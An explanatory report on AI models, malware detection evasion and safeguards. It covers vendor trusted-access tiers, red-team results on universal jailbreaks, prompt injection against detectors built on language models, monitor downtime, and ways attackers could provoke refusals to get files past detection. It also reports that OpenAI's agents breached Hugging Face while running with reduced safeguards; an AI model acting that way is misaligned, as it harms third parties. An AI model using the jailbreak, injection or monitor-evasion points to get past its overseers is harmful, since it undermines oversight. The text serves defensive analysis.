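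None of these figures covers evasion separately, and OpenAI's position on it is unclear. In February 2026 it listed "Detection Evasion and Bypass Investigation" among the uses that trusted access supports. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) said that safeguards would continue to block stealth and malware deployment, even for approved defenders. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI lets testers study a weakness in a detector but not hide malware on somebody else's system. A tester who needs a working sample for a client's network could still be blocked.

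Anthropic has moved towards wider access. Under an earlier version of its rules, it could unlock high-risk dual uses for approved applicants, but not prohibited uses. Since October 2026, its *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers for its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, writing detection rules | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
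| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, imitating attackers, developing offensive tools | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only, up to 25 users | None |

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, but evasion isn't on that list. Red Team Access presumably covers at least some evasion, since imitating an attacker realistically involves trying to avoid detection.

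To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to show that it registered at least a year ago, advertises testing services and employs at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It also needs recent evidence of its work, such as a client reference. Independent researchers aren't eligible. An approved firm needs separate permission to do work for clients, and everyone enrolled has to let Anthropic retain data, with limited exceptions. Some testing firms may find data retention hard to accept because they often handle their clients' secrets.

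Approval can be quick for an individual with simpler needs. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Anthropic's safeguards blocked his security work and the company approved him for dual-use activities a few days after he applied.

Attackers can get past identity checks. Criminals have used shell companies to pass checks meant for legitimate businesses and get valid code-signing certificates. Attackers can take over an honest employee's account, which is why OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026 and Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login methods for its higher tiers. Trusted access also concentrates the remaining risk, because one wrongly approved attacker gets a model with few restrictions.

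A model may cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach. Approved users also run models with reduced safeguards, so they need to isolate and monitor their agents.

### How well the safeguards held in tests

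Skilled testers have repeatedly found universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. The table gives the published results for OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards.

| Model | Testers | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Red teams recruited for the test | 1,375 hours | 6 complete universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | AISI | About 10 hours | A universal jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of requests within 200 attempts each |
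| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private companies | Not published | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

The recruited teams tested GPT-5.3-Codex's safety reasoner with earlier models and needed an average of about 230 hours for each complete jailbreak. OpenAI noted that the more skilled groups were faster. In a second exercise lasting 2,151 hours, red teams looked for harmful content that the safety reasoner failed to block, and experts confirmed 132 cases. OpenAI did not delay the release over these findings, but promised to fix the gaps and argued that other safeguards would still detect a user who got past the safety reasoner.

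AISI's first result somewhat supports that argument, because a jailbreak that may need up to 200 attempts at a request could draw attention to the account long before it succeeds. But the test didn't include an account team that could have stepped in, so it doesn't show whether enforcement would have been quick enough. AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 is more worrying because it worked on all the requests, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent.

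OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's test, but AISI couldn't verify the final set because of a configuration error in the version OpenAI gave it. OpenAI's other outside testers confirmed that the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had found. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would block new ones.

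Astra's result looks much better, and the four companies had more help than an ordinary attacker, including feedback on which safeguard had blocked each attempt. OpenAI also ran automated searches, which used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised AI processor) for one part of the tests alone. The searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

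OpenAI rated jailbreaks for Astra partly by how well the jailbroken model performed on ExploitBench, which measures exploit development. A jailbreak that left the model worse at writing exploits but still able to disguise malware might therefore have received a low rating. Testers could check for this by measuring the functional evasion rate of the jailbroken model's code.

Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI several versions of its classifiers to attack before it deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and used their findings to strengthen the system. It has since proposed rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. Under the draft, Anthropic would stop scoring a jailbreak that offered nothing beyond existing tools and class it as informational.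 This would include a jailbreak that only matched the antivirus evasion services criminals can already rent.

### Open weights and later specialisation

None of the layers on the developer's servers applies to a downloaded copy of a model, and further training can remove the refusals.

A developer of a hosted model can't stop attackers from using AI to evade antivirus software just by improving its own safeguards, because they can use another developer's model. Suppose an attacker gets 50% of his programs past an antivirus product with the best hosted model and 30% with an open one. Perfect safeguards on the hosted model would reduce his success rate by only 20 percentage points, and once an open model reached 50%, they would no longer reduce it at all. OpenAI expects powerful dual-use abilities to spread rapidly, so it thinks supporting defenders will become centrally important in the medium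 term.

Specialised training like that used for Dante-7B can narrow the gap sooner, and a developer who publishes weights cannot stop it afterwards. Before publishing, the developer can reduce the model's evasion skills, though later training may restore them. The developer can also delay publication while defenders prepare. Securing an unreleased model's weights matters too, because a stolen copy, like a published one, would run without the developer's monitors.

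### Helping security vendors before release

The best-documented form of help is access to the models. OpenAI gave a group of trusted customers early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to OpenAI, one of them, the security company SpecterOps, said the model took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks of occasional attempts. Two weeks after releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also named partners that make protective products, including the EDR vendor SentinelOne, which uses the model to help analysts investigate threats. Nearly 200 partners had tried GPT-5.5 before its release, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of them make security software.

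Access helps vendors work faster, but it doesn't necessarily show them what the model's evasive code looks like. A developer that has run an evasion test already has samples that got past a product, and it could give them to the vendor to train its detection on. This remains a proposal. OpenAI's descriptions of its work with vendors mention drafting detection rules and investigating incidents, but not sharing malware from its own tests. The nearest precedent is Outflank's release of Dante-7B, which lets both Microsoft and attackers generate as many samples as they like.

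Sharing samples would work only if the detector learned something general from them. Suppose a product misses 20% of a model's working samples. The developer gives the vendor some of them, keeps the rest and tests the updated product a month later. If the miss rate falls to 5% on the samples the developer kept but stays at 19% on code from a different model, the product has mostly learned to recognise the first model's coding style. The test would also need harmless programs from the first model, to check that the product doesn't flag everything the model writes, including code for ordinary programmers.

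The developer would also have to protect the samples. It could replace the harmful part of each program with a harmless marker and send the samples only to vendors that have signed an agreement. AMTSO's advice on agreements between testers and vendors would be a useful starting point. The developer could also include several competing vendors so that it doesn't favour one company's customers.

Coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing, is well documented for software. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for blind spots in antivirus software, although the first steps of disclosure could be the same.

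Detection blind spots are harder to close than software flaws. A software flaw is one company's to fix and usually has a specific fix, whereas a new way of hiding malware may work against a dozen antivirus products. A vendor may close the gap only for the samples it received, or may be unable to close it without flagging too many harmless programs. A sensible report to a vendor would include the type of behaviour its product missed, a set of samples and the test conditions. The developer could then retest with fresh code before announcing that the vendor has fixed the problem.

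### Detectors that use language models

Language models can also strengthen detection, since they can read a suspicious script and explain what it appears to do even if no vendor has seen it before. But the attacker writes that script and can use it to try to mislead the model, as FRUITSHELL's developer did. In 2026, ESET and Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reported further attempts.

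The general problem is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside material redirect a model from its task. Models are getting better at resisting it. In tests by OpenAI, Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. An attacker who can retry privately may still succeed against the better model. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 330 attempts would be about 50%. OpenAI's tests covered agents in general, so the rate for a malware detector could be quite different.

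Safeguards also weaken detectors built on commercial models. Such a detector inherits the model's refusals, and its requests may also have to pass the provider's monitor. Anthropic doesn't intend to block malware analysis, but acknowledges that its classifiers may do so by mistake. The model may also be more likely to decline to discuss a file the more openly malicious it looks.

Defenders must never treat a detector's refusal to analyse a file as a clean verdict. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 malicious files, flags 900, wrongly clears 50 and refuses to analyse the other 50. If the security product lets the refused files run, it misses 10% of the malware instead of 5%. An attacker who learned to provoke refusals reliably could get almost any file past such a product.

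A safer design has a separate "no verdict" result, which also covers errors and timeouts. The product can hold a file that gets this result and send it to a sandbox, another detector or a human analyst. It can also let the language model raise the suspicion score that other checks have given a file, but not lower it. An attacker who misleads the model then gains nothing against the remaining layers. This design gives those layers more work and, if the model raises too many scores, produces more false positives.

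The same precaution applies to the safety reasoner that monitors conversations with an AI model, because it is also a language model reading text that an attacker may have written. If it returns no verdict on the request to disguise a malicious program, the developer has to decide whether to show the user the answer anyway. OpenAI reports that its monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex were available more than 99.9% of the time. On a service that handles millions of requests, the remaining downtime could still give an attacker some unmonitored answers unless the system withholds them by default.
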